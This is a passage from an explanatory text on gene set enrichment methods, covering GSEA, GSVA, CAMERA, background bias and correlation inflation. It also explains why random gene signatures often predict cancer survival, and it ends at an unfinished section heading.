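The 2003 version used a stricter correction, meant to prevent even one false positive. Subramanian and colleagues dropped it because it often left no significant sets, and because "our primary goal is to generate hypotheses". The usual threshold of 0.25 reflects this aim. GSEA-MSigDB considers it reasonable for finding candidate hypotheses to test in later research, but recommends it only when the program shuffles patients. When the program shuffles genes, GSEA-MSigDB recommends 0.05. Readers of a study that explains a risk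 score, such as Liu and Wang's, may treat each set that passes 0.25 as a finding rather than a hypothesis.

### The leading edge

The leading edge of a positive score is the group of genes that produce it, which are the set's members at or before the peak of the running sum. In the ten-gene example, these are the genes at ranks 1 and 2, and the third member contributes nothing to the score. With p set to 0, all three would belong to the leading edge, so its membership depends on the weighting as well as the data.

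Comparing leading edges can show that the same few genes account for the significance of several sets. Subramanian and colleagues compared 33 cancer cell lines that had mutations in the gene for p53, a protein that halts the division of damaged cells, with 17 that did not. In the mutated lines, the gene set for the Ras signalling pathway passed the threshold, and sets for two other signalling pathways narrowly missed it. The three leading edges contained 16, 11 and 13 genes, and all of them included MAP2K1, RAF1, ELK1 and PIK3CA, so treating the pathways as separate evidence would count these four genes three times.

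### An early use on patient outcome

The 2005 paper also applied GSEA to survival in lung adenocarcinoma. It used expression data from 62 patients in Boston and 86 in Michigan and divided each cohort into good and poor outcomes. No gene in either cohort was significantly associated with outcome after correction for multiple testing. Only 12 of the 100 genes most strongly correlated with poor outcome in Boston were also in the top 100 in Michigan. Adding a third cohort, of 24 patients from Stanford, reduced the overlap to one gene.

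The two cohorts' rankings agreed much better than their top-100 lists did. When the researchers treated Boston's top 100 as a gene set and tested it on the Michigan ranking, its normalised score was 1.90 (p < 0.001). Michigan's top 100 scored 2.13 on the Boston ranking. Many of the genes on only one cohort's list were evidently still near the top of the other cohort's ranking.

The team then tested a catalogue of 522 functional gene sets, leaving out those with fewer than 15 genes. At a false discovery rate of 0.25, eight sets were enriched in Boston's poor-outcome patients and 11 in Michigan's. Five of the eight Boston sets were identical or related to six of the 11 Michigan sets. The Stanford dataset had no significant sets, which the researchers attribute mainly to its small size and missing data.

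Four of the sets appeared in both cohorts' results. Picking eight and 11 sets at random from the catalogue would give an average of about 0.2 matches, so the agreement is unlikely to be luck. But the four matches are not all independent, because two of them, "tRNA synthetases" and "aminoacyl tRNA biosynthesis", describe the same family of enzymes. The agreement also depends on the lenient threshold. At 0.05, one set would have passed in Boston and two in Michigan, with none in common.

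The researchers also looked at the 20 top-scoring sets from each cohort, significant or not. They linked 23 of these 60 sets to rapid cell division and its consequences, such as low oxygen, and 17 to a group of processes that included amino acid metabolism and growth signalling through a protein called mTOR. From this they speculated that rapamycin, a drug that blocks mTOR, might affect part of the poor-outcome signal. They cited separate experiments in mice and cell lines as evidence that the drug slows lung tumours.

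This analysis compared patients by their outcomes and used no risk score. Explaining a model involves comparing patients by its predictions instead. The calculation is the same, but agreement between cohorts then shows that tumours with high scores differ from tumours with low scores in a repeatable way, not what the model detects.

### A score for each tumour

Ordinary GSEA gives each gene set one score for a whole comparison, whereas single-sample methods give it a score for every tumour. *Systematic RNA interference reveals that oncogenic KRAS-driven cancers require TBK1* (Barbie, Tamayo and colleagues, 2009) introduced single-sample GSEA (ssGSEA). This method ranks the genes within one tumour from most to least expressed and compares how quickly the set's genes and all other genes accumulate along that ranking. The score is high if the set's genes are among the tumour's most expressed.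 Some genes, such as those for the cell's protein-making machinery, are highly expressed in nearly every tissue, so a set of such genes will score high in almost every tumour, and only differences in its score between tumours can be informative.

GSVA, or gene set variation analysis, compares tumours before it ranks genes. Hänzelmann, Castelo and Guinney (2013), in *GSVA*, describe the steps. For each gene, the program estimates what share of the cohort's tumours have lower expression than the tumour in question. It sorts that tumour's genes by this share and computes a running sum much like GSEA's, in which genes near either end of the ranking count most. Its usual score is

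score = |largest positive deviation| − |largest negative deviation|.

If half of a set's genes are unusually high in a tumour and the other half unusually low, the two deviations roughly cancel and the score is near zero. This score suits sets whose genes should all move in the same direction. For other sets, Hänzelmann and colleagues recommend using the single largest deviation, as in GSEA.

A GSVA score depends on the cohort. A gene with an expression of 8 is high in a cohort that averages 6 and low in one that averages 9, so the same tumour can have a positive score in one study and a negative score in another. Neither ssGSEA nor GSVA measures how fast a process runs. A score of 0.4 for "lipid metabolism" means that RNA from the set's genes is relatively plentiful in the sample, not that its cells process more fat.

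A simpler alternative is the combined z-score. It converts each gene's expression to standard deviations above or below the cohort average, adds the values for the set's k genes and divides the sum by √k, as described in the GSVA package guide from Bioconductor, a collection of open-source software for biology. If a set has 25 genes, each 0.4 standard deviations above average, its score is 25 × 0.4 / 5 = 2. This would be two standard deviations above the average score only if the genes varied independently, and genes in the same set often don't.

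Per-tumour scores are useful for explaining a risk score because they can be used in an ordinary regression. The regression that compares patients within hospitals works as well for a gene set's score as for a single gene's expression. GSVA doesn't compute p-values, so they have to come from the regression.

Hänzelmann and colleagues also related GSVA scores to survival in ovarian cancers from TCGA. They wrote that their two top-ranked gene sets suggest "two important survival mechanisms", DNA repair and the control of immunity. Their analysis had found only that survival differed between patients whose tumours had different scores for these sets.

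### Which claim the output addresses

GSEA takes the expression data, a label or score for each patient, and the gene sets as inputs, but not the model that produced the labels or scores. If one model scores slides by how pink they are and another by how tightly the cells are packed, and both put the same patients in the high-risk group, GSEA gives identical results for the two models. It can therefore provide evidence that gene expression differs between the risk groups, but it can't by itself establish that the model relies on the biology behind that difference.

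Enrichment analysis doesn't use patients' outcomes either, unless the groups were defined by outcome, as in the lung cancer study. Even then, the result is an association between expression and outcome, which doesn't show whether the claim about mechanism is true.

The difference itself may also have a cause other than the one the gene set's label suggests. According to GSEA-MSigDB, a very large number of significant sets can come from technical artefacts, such as differences between the laboratories that processed the samples. Subramanian and colleagues found a biological example when they compared 24 patients with acute lymphoid leukaemia and 24 with acute myeloid leukaemia, using gene sets that each covered one stretch of a chromosome. They expected enrichment to reveal stretches that one of the leukaemias often loses or duplicates, and four of the five significant sets fitted known changes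 of this kind. The fifth, 14q32, contains over 100 antibody genes that are active almost only in lymphoid cells. Its enrichment in lymphoid leukaemia came from the cell type the cancer started in, not from a change in the chromosome.

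## What the enrichment p-value tests

Enrichment programs differ in the null hypothesis they test and in how they simulate chance results, so the same p-value can mean different things in two studies.

### Competitive and self-contained null hypotheses

*Analyzing gene expression data in terms of gene sets* (Goeman and Bühlmann, 2007) classifies existing tests by their null hypothesis. The competitive null is that genes in the set are differentially expressed no more often than genes outside it. The self-contained null is that no gene in the set is differentially expressed. In both, "differentially expressed" means that a gene's expression truly differs between the kinds of patients under study, not just that the gene passed a test in one sample.

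Suppose that 20% of all genes truly differ between high-risk and low-risk tumours, and that 10 of the 50 genes in a set (also 20%) do. The competitive null is true for this set, but the self-contained null is false. If only two of the 50 genes differed, the self-contained null would still be false, even though 4% is a much smaller share than the 20% among all genes.

Self-contained tests therefore find more significant sets, and when thousands of genes differ they may find nearly all sets significant. Goeman and Bühlmann still prefer them because their null hypothesis has a clear meaning and they extend the ordinary single-gene test, giving the same test when a set contains one gene. A self-contained test can also treat all the measured genes as one set, which is a useful check on whether anything differs at all. A competitive test can't do this because no genes would be left to compare the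 set with.

The over-representation test and GSEA both use competitive statistics, meaning they compare a gene set with the genes outside it. How to compute a p-value from the statistic is a separate choice.

### Sampling genes or sampling patients

The over-representation test draws random lists of genes, so it treats the genes as the sample and the patients as fixed. Under this model, repeating the experiment would mean measuring new genes in the same patients, but in a real replication researchers recruit new patients and measure the same genes. A tiny p-value therefore does not guarantee that the next 200 patients will show the same difference.

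The sample size is also misleading, because this model counts genes instead of patients. A study of 16,000 genes in 20 patients has a sample size of 16,000. In 2004, Breitling and colleagues claimed that their gene-sampling method could produce statistically meaningful results without replication, even from a single pair of samples. Goeman and Bühlmann reply that the same reasoning would let a researcher test one gene in one pair of samples, by treating the gene as a set of one. Two tumours can differ in many related genes for many reasons, including how long each was left at room temperature.

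Gene sampling also assumes that genes vary independently, but genes in the same set often rise and fall together. Suppose two genes don't truly differ, and each has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. The chance that both pass is 0.25% if they are independent, but 5% if they always move together. False positives in correlated sets therefore come in clumps, which look like enrichment.

Goeman and Bühlmann measured the effect in a simulation. Each dataset had 10,000 genes, divided into 100 sets of 100, measured in two groups of 10 subjects. No gene truly differed between the groups. They selected genes with a p-value below 0.05 and ran an over-representation test on every set. They repeated this for 5,000 datasets at each level of correlation. The table gives the share of sets that the test wrongly rejected.

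| Correlation between genes in a set | Rejected at a nominal 0.05 | Rejected at 0.001 | Rejected at 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2% | 0.058% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 3.3% | 0.061% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 3.8% | 0.13% | 0.0012% |
| 0.3 | 5.8% | 0.70% | 0.058% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 4.9% | 1.8% |

At a nominal level of 0.001, the test should reject 0.1% of sets. It rejected 0.7% at a correlation of 0.3 and 4.9% at 0.5. The error is worst for the smallest p-values, which remain significant after correction for testing thousands of sets. At a correlation of 0.5, almost 2% of sets had a p-value below one in a million.

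### How correlation inflates the variance

Weak correlations did little harm in that simulation, but they do much more harm to tests that average a signed statistic over the genes in a set. Suppose a set has m genes, each with a statistic zᵢ that has a variance of 1 under the null hypothesis, and the average correlation between pairs is ρ. The variance of their mean is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, divided by m²:

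var(z̄) = [m + m(m − 1)ρ] / m² = [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m.

With independent genes it would be 1/m. Correlation multiplies it by the variance inflation factor,

VIF = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

For 100 genes with an average correlation of 0.05, the variance inflation factor is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. The set's mean is therefore about as precise as the mean of 17 independent genes (100/5.95), and its standard deviation is 2.44 times what it would be if the genes were independent. If a test that assumes independence puts the mean 2.58 standard deviations from zero (p = 0.01), the correct distance is 1.06 standard deviations (p = 0.29).

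Wu and Smyth (2012), in *Camera*, simulated this case with two groups of four samples and no true differences. Four existing tests, which either randomised genes or used an equivalent calculation, rejected the null hypothesis in 24% to 28% of 10,000 datasets at a nominal level of 1%. That is close to the 29% the formula predicts.

Their own test, CAMERA, estimates ρ from the variation that remains after subtracting each group's average, and puts the inflation factor into an ordinary comparison of means. With N measured genes, it computes

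t = (z̄_in − z̄_out) / (s √(VIF/m + 1/(N − m))),

where z̄_in and z̄_out are the average statistics inside and outside the set and s is the standard deviation of the gene statistics. In the same simulation it rejected 0.9% of the time.

Wu and Smyth found this kind of correlation in 94 breast cancers. Even after they removed differences between tumour subtypes, 96% of the more than 3,000 MSigDB gene sets they examined had a positive average correlation. The average was only 0.039 in a set of 580 genes with raised expression in basal-like breast cancer, an aggressive subtype. That still gives an inflation factor of about 24, so the set carries only as much information as about 25 independent genes. Bioconductor's *gene set correlations*, a set of teaching slides, suggests that uncorrected batch effects are the most important source of such correlations, followed by large stretches of chromosome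 that cancers duplicate, and then by gene regulation.

CAMERA also has drawbacks. *Recurrent functional misinterpretation of RNA-seq data caused by sample-specific gene length bias* applied it to seven datasets in which tests that assume independence had found both a true gene set and a false one. CAMERA removed the false set in all seven but missed the true one in two. *Quantitative set analysis for gene expression* criticises CAMERA's assumption that all genes in a set vary equally, which can distort the inflation factor.

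Wu and Smyth later changed CAMERA's default so that it no longer estimates a correlation for each set. RDocumentation's *limma (version 3.28.14)* suggests a preset correlation of 0.01 as a compromise, because estimating the correlation controls errors rigorously but can push tightly co-regulated, interpretable sets down the list. If the preset is 0.01 and the true correlation is 0.05, a set of 100 genes has a false-positive rate of about 14% at a nominal 1%. Readers therefore can't judge how well a study controlled for correlation if it reports only that it used CAMERA.

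### What GSEA randomises

GSEA can randomise either patients or genes, depending on the mode.

| Mode | What the program randomises | Correlations between genes |
|---|---|---|
| GSEA with shuffled patient labels | Patients | Kept |
| GSEA with random gene sets | Genes | Lost |
| GSEAPreranked, which takes a finished ranking | Genes | Lost |
| GSEA in clusterProfiler, an R package that also takes a finished ranking | Genes | Lost |

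In *To Tweak or Not to Tweak*, Wünsch, Sauer and colleagues (2024) tested enrichment programs on data with no real signal. They took gene expression from the cells of 69 Nigerian men and women and shuffled the sex labels ten times, so any enriched set found after shuffling is a false positive. With default settings, both programs that take a finished ranking found well over zero enriched sets in most of the shuffled datasets.

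Irizarry and colleagues defended a simple test that ignores correlation between genes, because gene statistics in several datasets looked close enough to independent. *The Limitations of Simple Gene Set Enrichment Analysis Assuming Gene Independence* (2011) compared this test with GSEA on 50 datasets, and the simple test found many more significant gene sets throughout. The extra sets could reflect greater power, but the simulations and the shuffled data make it more likely that many of them are false positives.

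Shuffling patients solves the correlation problem but creates a mismatch between the null hypothesis and the test statistic. It breaks the link between the score and every gene, inside and outside the set, so the null hypothesis is that no gene is associated with the score. GSEA's running sum, however, compares the set with other genes. Goeman and Bühlmann call such tests hybrids and point out that their error rate under the competitive null is unclear. They suspect that the mismatch reduces GSEA's power and so helps explain its lenient threshold of 0.25.

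The mismatch is a particular problem for a score computed from gene expression, because some genes must then differ between the risk groups. The hypothesis that no gene differs is therefore false before the test begins.

### Choosing the background

An over-representation test needs a background, which is the list of genes that could have been selected. Suppose a researcher selects 500 genes and tests a set of 200. Against a background of 20,000 genes, the expected overlap is 500 × 200 / 20,000 = 5. But if the tissue expresses only 10,000 genes, including all 200 in the set, the other 10,000 could never have been selected and the expected overlap is 10. An overlap of 10 has a p-value of about 0.55 with the correct background of 10,000 genes, but about 0.03 if the researcher uses all 20,000.

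The wrong background favours sets of genes that the tissue normally expresses. Timmons, Szkop and Gallagher (2015), in *Multiple sources of bias confound functional enrichment analysis of global -omics data*, call this biological bias, and write that researchers should learn more from enrichment analysis than "that we are studying that tissue". They also describe two technical biases, which arise because measurement platforms cover some gene categories better than others and detect some genes more reliably. In one of their examples, researchers compared muscle before and after bed rest using about 40,000 statistical tests without correcting for multiple testing. Enrichment analysis of the resulting list pointed to energy and protein metabolism, which made the list look credible. But muscle normally expresses many metabolic genes, so an unreliable list of muscle genes could have given a similar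 result.

Timmons and colleagues conclude that enrichment can't prove that a gene list is plausible or valid. They recommend stricter thresholds and publishing the background list with the results. They concede that no background is perfect, because no technology detects all RNA equally well.

Bora, McKenzie and Ziemann (2026), in *Ten common mistakes that could ruin your enrichment analysis*, measured how the choice of background genes affected results from leukaemia cells treated with the drug azacitidine. Using only the detected genes as background gave 207 significant pathways. Using all annotated genes added 601 false positives. In 100 simulations with the wrong background, some cancer-related gene sets were false positives every time, and a cancer researcher would probably find such results convincing.

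Bora and colleagues recommend avoiding the problem by switching to a method like GSEA, which ranks only measured genes. But a competitive test still depends on which genes the researcher leaves in the ranking. Suppose 30 of the 100 genes in a set differ, as do 3,980 of the 19,900 genes outside it. The set is above average, at 30% against 20%. If the researcher removes 9,900 barely expressed genes outside the set that don't differ, the share outside rises to 3,980 of 10,000, or about 40%. The set is now below average, although nothing about the patients has changed. Tripathi, Glazko and Emmert-Streib found in *Ensuring the statistical soundness of competitive gene set approaches* that such filtering severely affects GSEA and two related methods.

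### How often published analyses get this right

Wijesooriya, Jadaan and colleagues (2022), in *Urgent need for consistent standards in functional enrichment analysis*, checked 235 enrichment analyses from 186 randomly selected open-access articles published in 2019. Of the 197 over-representation analyses, only eight described an appropriate background. Of the 221 analyses that used a statistical test, about 102 gave no sign of correcting for multiple testing, a share the team reports as 43%. Only 35 of the 235 analyses (15%) had none of the major problems on the team's list.

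The background figure includes both bad analysis and bad reporting, since some researchers may have used a suitable background without mentioning it, and readers can't tell which happened. More than half of the GSEA analyses also didn't state the gene weighting, the ranking method or whether the program shuffled patients or genes. When the team extended the survey to 1,630 analyses, quality had almost no relation to the journal's rank or to the number of citations.

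To see whether these errors matter, Wijesooriya and colleagues reanalysed seven RNA datasets, in which only about 38% of annotated genes were detectable. They listed the gene sets that were significant with the right background and those that were significant with the wrong one. Of the sets on at least one list, an average of only 44% were on both.

### The case for competitive tests

Despite these problems, there is a strong argument for competitive tests. Cancer changes so much of the genome that rejecting "no gene in this set differs" may be uninteresting. Wu and Smyth argue that researchers usually want to separate the most important processes from the rest, which requires a comparison between genes. The comparison also gives some protection against technical faults. If a fault raises every gene by the same amount, all self-contained nulls become false, but the difference between a set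 and the other genes doesn't change. A fault that affects a particular set, such as the low-oxygen genes in the pinkness example, would still produce a significant result in both kinds of test.

Wu and Smyth tested CAMERA by comparing basal-like breast cancers with five other subtypes. The most significant set was a published signature of basal-like cancer, and 30 of the top 35 sets came from breast cancer research, compared with only 127 of the 3,269 sets in the whole collection. GSEA found more sets in the same data, but not the basal-like signatures. This shows that a competitive test can recover a known difference, although this difference was fairly easy to recover because earlier researchers had built many of these signatures by comparing the same subtypes.

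In a broader benchmark, *Toward a gold standard for benchmarking gene set enrichment analysis*, Geistlinger, Csaba and colleagues (2020) compared 10 methods on 75 datasets covering 42 diseases, most of them cancers. To decide which gene sets counted as correct answers, they scored every set's relevance to each disease using a database that combines experimental evidence with how often papers mention a gene and the disease together. A method did well if it ranked the relevant sets near the top. The methods differed in how well they did this, and the share of sets they found significant depended on the null hypothesis they tested.

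This is a reasonable way to compare methods when nobody knows the true answer, but it favours methods that agree with the literature. A method that ranked well-studied processes highly for every cancer could score well without detecting anything specific to a dataset. The datasets also compare cases with controls, whereas explaining a risk score means comparing patients with the same disease. An earlier benchmark, *A Comparison of Gene Set Analysis Methods*, similarly assumed that a disease's own pathways in KEGG and another database are relevant to any study of that disease.

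Benchmarks have not settled which enrichment method to use. Wünsch and colleagues note that there are around 150 over-representation and ranking-based methods, most benchmarks cover only a few, and some methods rank near the top in one benchmark and near the bottom in another.

### Trying several analyses

With so little guidance, a researcher can try several reasonable analyses and report the one with the most interesting result. Wünsch and colleagues imitated a well-meaning researcher doing this. They started from the default settings of seven methods and changed one choice at a time, such as how to filter genes, how to rank them or which gene-set database to use, each time keeping the option that gave the most enriched sets.

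In one shuffled dataset, changing how GSEA weights genes raised the number of enriched sets from 0 to 40. In another, the number rose from 12 to 196 with GSEAPreranked after the researchers changed the method for comparing genes and weighted all genes in a set equally. The GSEA manual describes equal weighting as conservative, so a researcher could easily have justified using it. Two over-representation programs, GOSeq and DAVID, found no enriched sets in the shuffled data under any settings, and PADOG, another method that shuffles patients, never found more than one. The risk of reporting false enrichment therefore depends on more than how many settings a method offers.

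A researcher explaining a risk score must also choose whether to split patients at the median or compare the top and bottom quarters, and whether to adjust for hospital and stage. If ten independent analyses each had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Analyses of the same data overlap, so the real chance would be lower, but still above 5%.

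The safest remedy is to fix one analysis in advance. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* (2024) proposes a correction for researchers who want to try several. They run every planned analysis and keep the smallest p-value. They then shuffle the patients many times, rerun all the analyses on each shuffled dataset and record its smallest p-value. If the smallest p-value from the real data is 0.01, and 70 of 1,000 shuffled datasets produce one at least that small, the corrected value is about 0.07. The correction covers only the analyses that researchers include in it, so any analysis they try but leave out would still bias the result.

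### Small cohorts

A single planned analysis can still give a different result in another group of patients. Degen and Medo (2025), in *Replicability of bulk RNA-Seq differential expression and enrichment analysis results*, drew small cohorts at random from 18 large datasets. Eight datasets compared tumours with normal tissue, and six compared subtypes of breast cancer. They drew 100 cohorts from each dataset at each of ten sizes, from three to 15 samples per group, and compared each cohort's results with those from the full dataset.

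With 15 samples per group, the median precision for enriched gene sets was 0.75, meaning that a quarter of the sets that were significant in the small cohorts were not significant in the full dataset. The median recall was 0.73, so the small cohorts missed about a quarter of the sets that were significant in the full dataset. For single genes, precision was higher, at 0.95, but recall was only 0.41, so the small cohorts missed most of the genes that differed between groups.

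The figures measure how stable the results are, not how often they are right, because the full datasets are an imperfect standard. Degen and Medo used a GSEA mode that takes a finished ranking and ignores correlations between genes, so some sets that were significant in the full data may themselves be false positives. A set that was significant because of a confounder in the full data would also count as a correct finding.

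Results varied widely between datasets. The dataset comparing luminal A with luminal B breast cancers, two similar subtypes, had the fewest genes that passed the threshold but one of the largest numbers of enriched sets. Comparing high-risk with low-risk tumours of one cancer type is probably more like this than like comparing tumour with normal tissue.

Degen and Medo also propose a check for researchers with only one small cohort. They resample its patients with replacement, recompute the differences in expression and correlate the new gene ranking with the original one. An average correlation above 0.9 suggests that most of the differing genes will replicate, and one below 0.8 is a reason for caution. The check predicts precision somewhat less well for gene sets than for genes. *Gene set bagging for estimating replicability of gene set analyses* (2013) also resamples patients, but repeats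 the enrichment test itself and counts how often each set is significant. In simulations with the over-representation test, this proportion agreed better between independent datasets than the p-value did among significant sets, but not across all sets.

### What a valid p-value leaves open

Even without these errors, a weak correlation can have a small p-value. In a cohort of 1,404 patients, the size of the Japanese cohort that Loeffler and colleagues scored, a gene set whose activity correlates with the risk score at only 0.09 has a p-value of about 0.0007, but the correlation accounts for just 0.8% of the variation in the scores (0.09²). The set could appear near the top of a results table without explaining much about why one patient scores higher than another.

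Rejecting chance also does not identify the reason for the association. Shuffling patients breaks the score's links with gene expression, hospital, stage and everything else. In the North and South example, 90 of the 100 high-risk patients came from North. Shuffling all 200 patients puts about 50 North patients in each group, so the shuffled groups hardly differ in the low-oxygen set and the real difference of 1.6 stands out. If the researcher instead shuffles patients only within each hospital, every shuffled high-risk group still has 90 patients from North. The shuffled differences then also average 1.6, so the real difference is unremarkable.

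Shuffling within hospitals works only for recorded confounders. It also can't show what the model detects, because the test uses the model's scores but not the model itself.

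## Why almost any gene set can track tumour outcome

To argue that a biological process matters to cancer patients, researchers often study it in cultured cells or animals, list the genes whose expression changes along with it (a gene signature), and show that the expression of those genes in tumours predicts how long patients live. This last step is convincing only if most other gene lists would not also predict survival. Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, found that in breast cancer most lists do. They compare the problem to the link between television sets and life expectancy, which are correlated across countries only because both increase with national wealth.

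### Signatures of laughter and social defeat

The team used expression data from 295 patients at the Netherlands Cancer Institute, 79 of whom died during follow-up. They began with three signatures that have no obvious connection to cancer, and all three predicted survival. One came from the blood cells of people who had laughed after a meal, another from the brains of mice that had lost fights, and the third from skin cells taken from different parts of the body.

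For each signature, the researchers computed its first principal component, the weighted sum of the signature's genes that varies most between patients. They split the patients at the median of this sum and compared the survival of the two halves. They didn't use survival data to choose the weights or the cut-off, so overfitting can't explain the result.

They then tested 1,890 gene sets from a part of MSigDB that curators compile from publications and pathway databases. Of these, 67% predicted survival with a p-value below 0.05, and 23% with a p-value below 0.00001. Many of the sets come from cancer research, so the team also drew a random set of equal size for each one. The random sets did slightly better, at 77% and 30%.

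Larger random signatures were more likely to be significant. More than 90% of those with over 100 genes were significant. For the two largest sizes, 714 and 1,345 genes, all 1,000 random signatures were significant. Even among single genes, 26% predicted survival at p < 0.05.

A fair test of a signature therefore compares it with random signatures of the same size. Venet and colleagues compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random ones. Most of the 47 came from studies that used the link with survival to argue that a process, such as wound healing or the response to low oxygen, matters in human cancer. In the Dutch patients, 42 of the 47 again predicted survival, but 28 of the 47 were no better than random, that is, they did not beat the best 5% of random signatures. (The paper's results section gives 18 as passing, which would leave 29.) Eleven did worse than the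 median random signature.

The team found the same pattern in a second cohort of nearly 400 patients, and when they used relapse instead of death as the outcome. In all four analyses, between 29% and 40% of published signatures beat the best 5% of random ones.

### One signal in thousands of genes

Venet and colleagues trace the effect to proliferation, or cell division. Dividing cells express thousands of genes at higher levels than resting cells do, so bulk expression partly reflects how many cells in a sample are dividing. Doctors have known for decades that breast cancers with many dividing cells have a worse prognosis.

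To measure proliferation, the researchers started from PCNA, a protein that helps copy DNA. Pathologists often stain for it to count dividing cells. The researchers correlated every gene's expression with that of PCNA across 36 normal tissues and kept the top 1%, or 131 of 13,077 genes. A tumour's meta-PCNA index is the median expression of these genes. The researchers chose the genes using data from healthy tissue, without any information about cancer or survival.

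The next step was to remove the index from the expression data. For each gene j, they fitted a straight line across the patients i,

xᵢⱼ = aⱼ + bⱼmᵢ + eᵢⱼ,

where xᵢⱼ is the gene's expression, mᵢ is the patient's meta-PCNA index and eᵢⱼ is what the line leaves unexplained. They then replaced each expression value with the gene's average plus eᵢⱼ, which leaves no linear relation between the gene and the index. After this adjustment most of the published signatures lost most of their link with survival, though a few remained strongly predictive. Any procedure that damages the data would also weaken the link, so the team repeated the adjustment with the index values shuffled among the patients. The signatures then predicted survival as well as before.

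The signatures that correlated most strongly with the index also predicted survival best. Differences in this correlation accounted for 90% of the variation in the 47 hazard ratios. In the Dutch data, 58% of all measured genes correlated significantly with the index, so a random signature of any size is likely to contain many of them.

A simple model shows why larger random signatures do better. Suppose that half of all genes correlate with proliferation at 0.3 or −0.3, that the other half don't correlate with it, and that the genes have nothing else in common. Draw k genes at random, reverse the sign of those that fall as proliferation rises, and average them. The first principal component does roughly this in a large set. If k/2 of the genes are related to proliferation, the average correlates with it at

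0.3(k/2) / √(k + (k/2)(k/2 − 1) × 0.3²).

Each gene's own variation largely cancels out in the average, while the part that the genes share adds up. If proliferation correlates at 0.3 with early death and is the only link between these genes and death, a cohort of 295 patients would typically give the following results:

| Genes | Correlation with proliferation | Correlation with early death | p-value |
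|---|---|---|---|
| 1 related gene | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 10 random genes | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 100 random genes | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.00001 |

The same reasoning helps explain why published signatures for one cancer can share few genes and still predict about equally well. *Removing the association of random gene sets and survival time in cancers* notes how little such signatures overlap. If thousands of genes carry the same signal, two research teams can pick different genes and still measure that signal.

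### Why deleting cell-cycle genes does not help

Some researchers have tried to rule out proliferation by deleting known cell-cycle genes from their signatures. In the model above, suppose a set of 100 genes contains 50 related to proliferation, and a researcher recognises and deletes 20 of them. The remaining 80 genes still correlate with proliferation at 0.72, down from 0.84.

Venet and colleagues found the same problem in a published embryonic stem cell signature. They deleted every gene that appeared in any of three lists of cell-cycle genes. This removed the genes most strongly correlated with the meta-PCNA index, but the remaining genes still correlated with it far more than genes in general did (p = 10⁻²⁵). Finding no cell-cycle gene sets in an enrichment analysis therefore doesn't rule out proliferation as the explanation.

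Adjusting every gene for the index works better because it also corrects genes that track proliferation but that nobody has labelled as proliferation genes. However, if the index measures proliferation poorly in a dataset, the adjustment leaves some of its effect in the data. The adjustment can also hide a real cause of death. If an overactive growth signal kills patients by making their tumours divide faster, adjusting for proliferation would make that signal look irrelevant, because proliferation is the step through which it causes death.

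### Substitutes with a different biological meaning

A random signature may by chance contain genes from the same biological process as the published signature it is compared with, so its success could support the published interpretation. *Are There Limits in Explainability of Prognostic Biomarkers?* (Emmert-Streib, Manjang and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments that exclude this possibility. The researchers look up every biological process that GO assigns to any gene in a signature. They remove all genes that belong to any of those processes, along with known proliferation genes, and draw random sets of the signature's size from the remaining genes. These sets therefore share no GO process with the signature. The researchers call a set that predicts survival a surrogate for the signature.

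In experiments of this kind on 80 published signatures for breast and prostate cancer, researchers found substitutes that predicted outcome about as well as the originals. They concluded that the signatures predict outcome but don't explain the disease.

The experiments show that a signature's ability to predict outcome can't establish the biological story told about it, because gene sets with different stories predict outcome too. But they don't show that the story is false. Yellowed fingers and the number of ashtrays in a home both predict lung cancer, and this is no evidence that inhaling smoke is harmless. If a process shortens patients' lives, it will probably alter the expression of many genes outside the process, and those genes will predict survival as well.

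Two details of the method also make substitutes easier to find. It defines a gene's biological meaning as its list of GO processes, so a gene with an unrecorded role in cell division counts as unrelated to cell division. The team's proposed test for new signatures counts a random set as a substitute if it separates the survival curves significantly after a strict correction for multiple testing. With enough random draws, a signature of the true cause could easily fail this test. Emmert-Streib and colleagues acknowledge that passing the test would not prove that a signature has biological meaning.

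### Other cancers

*Association between expression of random gene sets and survival* (Shimoni, 2018) repeated the random-signature test on 34 TCGA datasets, two of which combine cancers that also appear separately. For each dataset, Shimoni drew 5,000 random sets of 64 genes and counted how many predicted survival. About 5% should do so by chance. The share was significantly higher in 17 datasets, close to 5% in 10 and significantly lower in 7.

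| Cancer | Random sets that predict survival | After adjusting for meta-PCNA |
|---|---|---|
| Glioblastoma and lower-grade glioma combined | 99% | 88% |
| Clear cell kidney cancer | 82% | 68% |
| Lung adenocarcinoma | 45% | 19% |
| Liver cancer | 34% | 4% |
| Breast cancer | 21% | 14% |
| Colon cancer | 3% | 1% |
| Rectal cancer | 2% | 2% |

So the effect is common but not universal, and even in breast cancer it was much weaker than in the Dutch cohort. The figures are also less certain than 5,000 independent draws would make them, because all the draws use the same patients and many split them in nearly the same way. If that split matched survival by luck, hundreds of random sets would become significant together, and if it didn't, almost none would. This may be why some datasets fall below 5%. Such luck is unlikely to explain an excess in 17 of 34 datasets, though. Shimoni also divided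 each of these 17 datasets randomly into halves and tested the same gene sets in both. In bladder cancer, 28% of the sets predicted survival in a given half and 12% did so in both, compared with the 8% expected if the halves were unrelated.

Adjusting for the meta-PCNA index removed the excess in only two of the 17 datasets, liver and pancreatic cancer. In breast cancer it removed less than half of it. Shimoni suggests that the index may not transfer well between measurement technologies, and that many datasets also mix distinct subtypes of a cancer. The clearest example of mixing is in brain tumours, where random sets predicted survival 7% of the time in glioblastoma and 80% in lower-grade glioma, but 99% when the two were combined. Glioblastoma is far deadlier, and the two tumours differ in so many genes that nearly any set can tell them apart.

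To test this idea, Shimoni clustered the tumours by gene expression and repeated the analysis within each cluster. Of 106 clusters from datasets where the share of predictive random gene sets had deviated from 5%, 65 no longer showed a deviation. Subtypes account for only part of this change, because smaller groups make any effect harder to detect, and 32 of 106 random subgroups of the same sizes also lost the deviation. In breast cancer, the share fell to between 4% and 7% within the standard subtypes. This doesn't rule out proliferation as an explanation, because breast cancer subtypes also differ in how fast they grow.

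### A comparison of 10,000 breast cancer signatures

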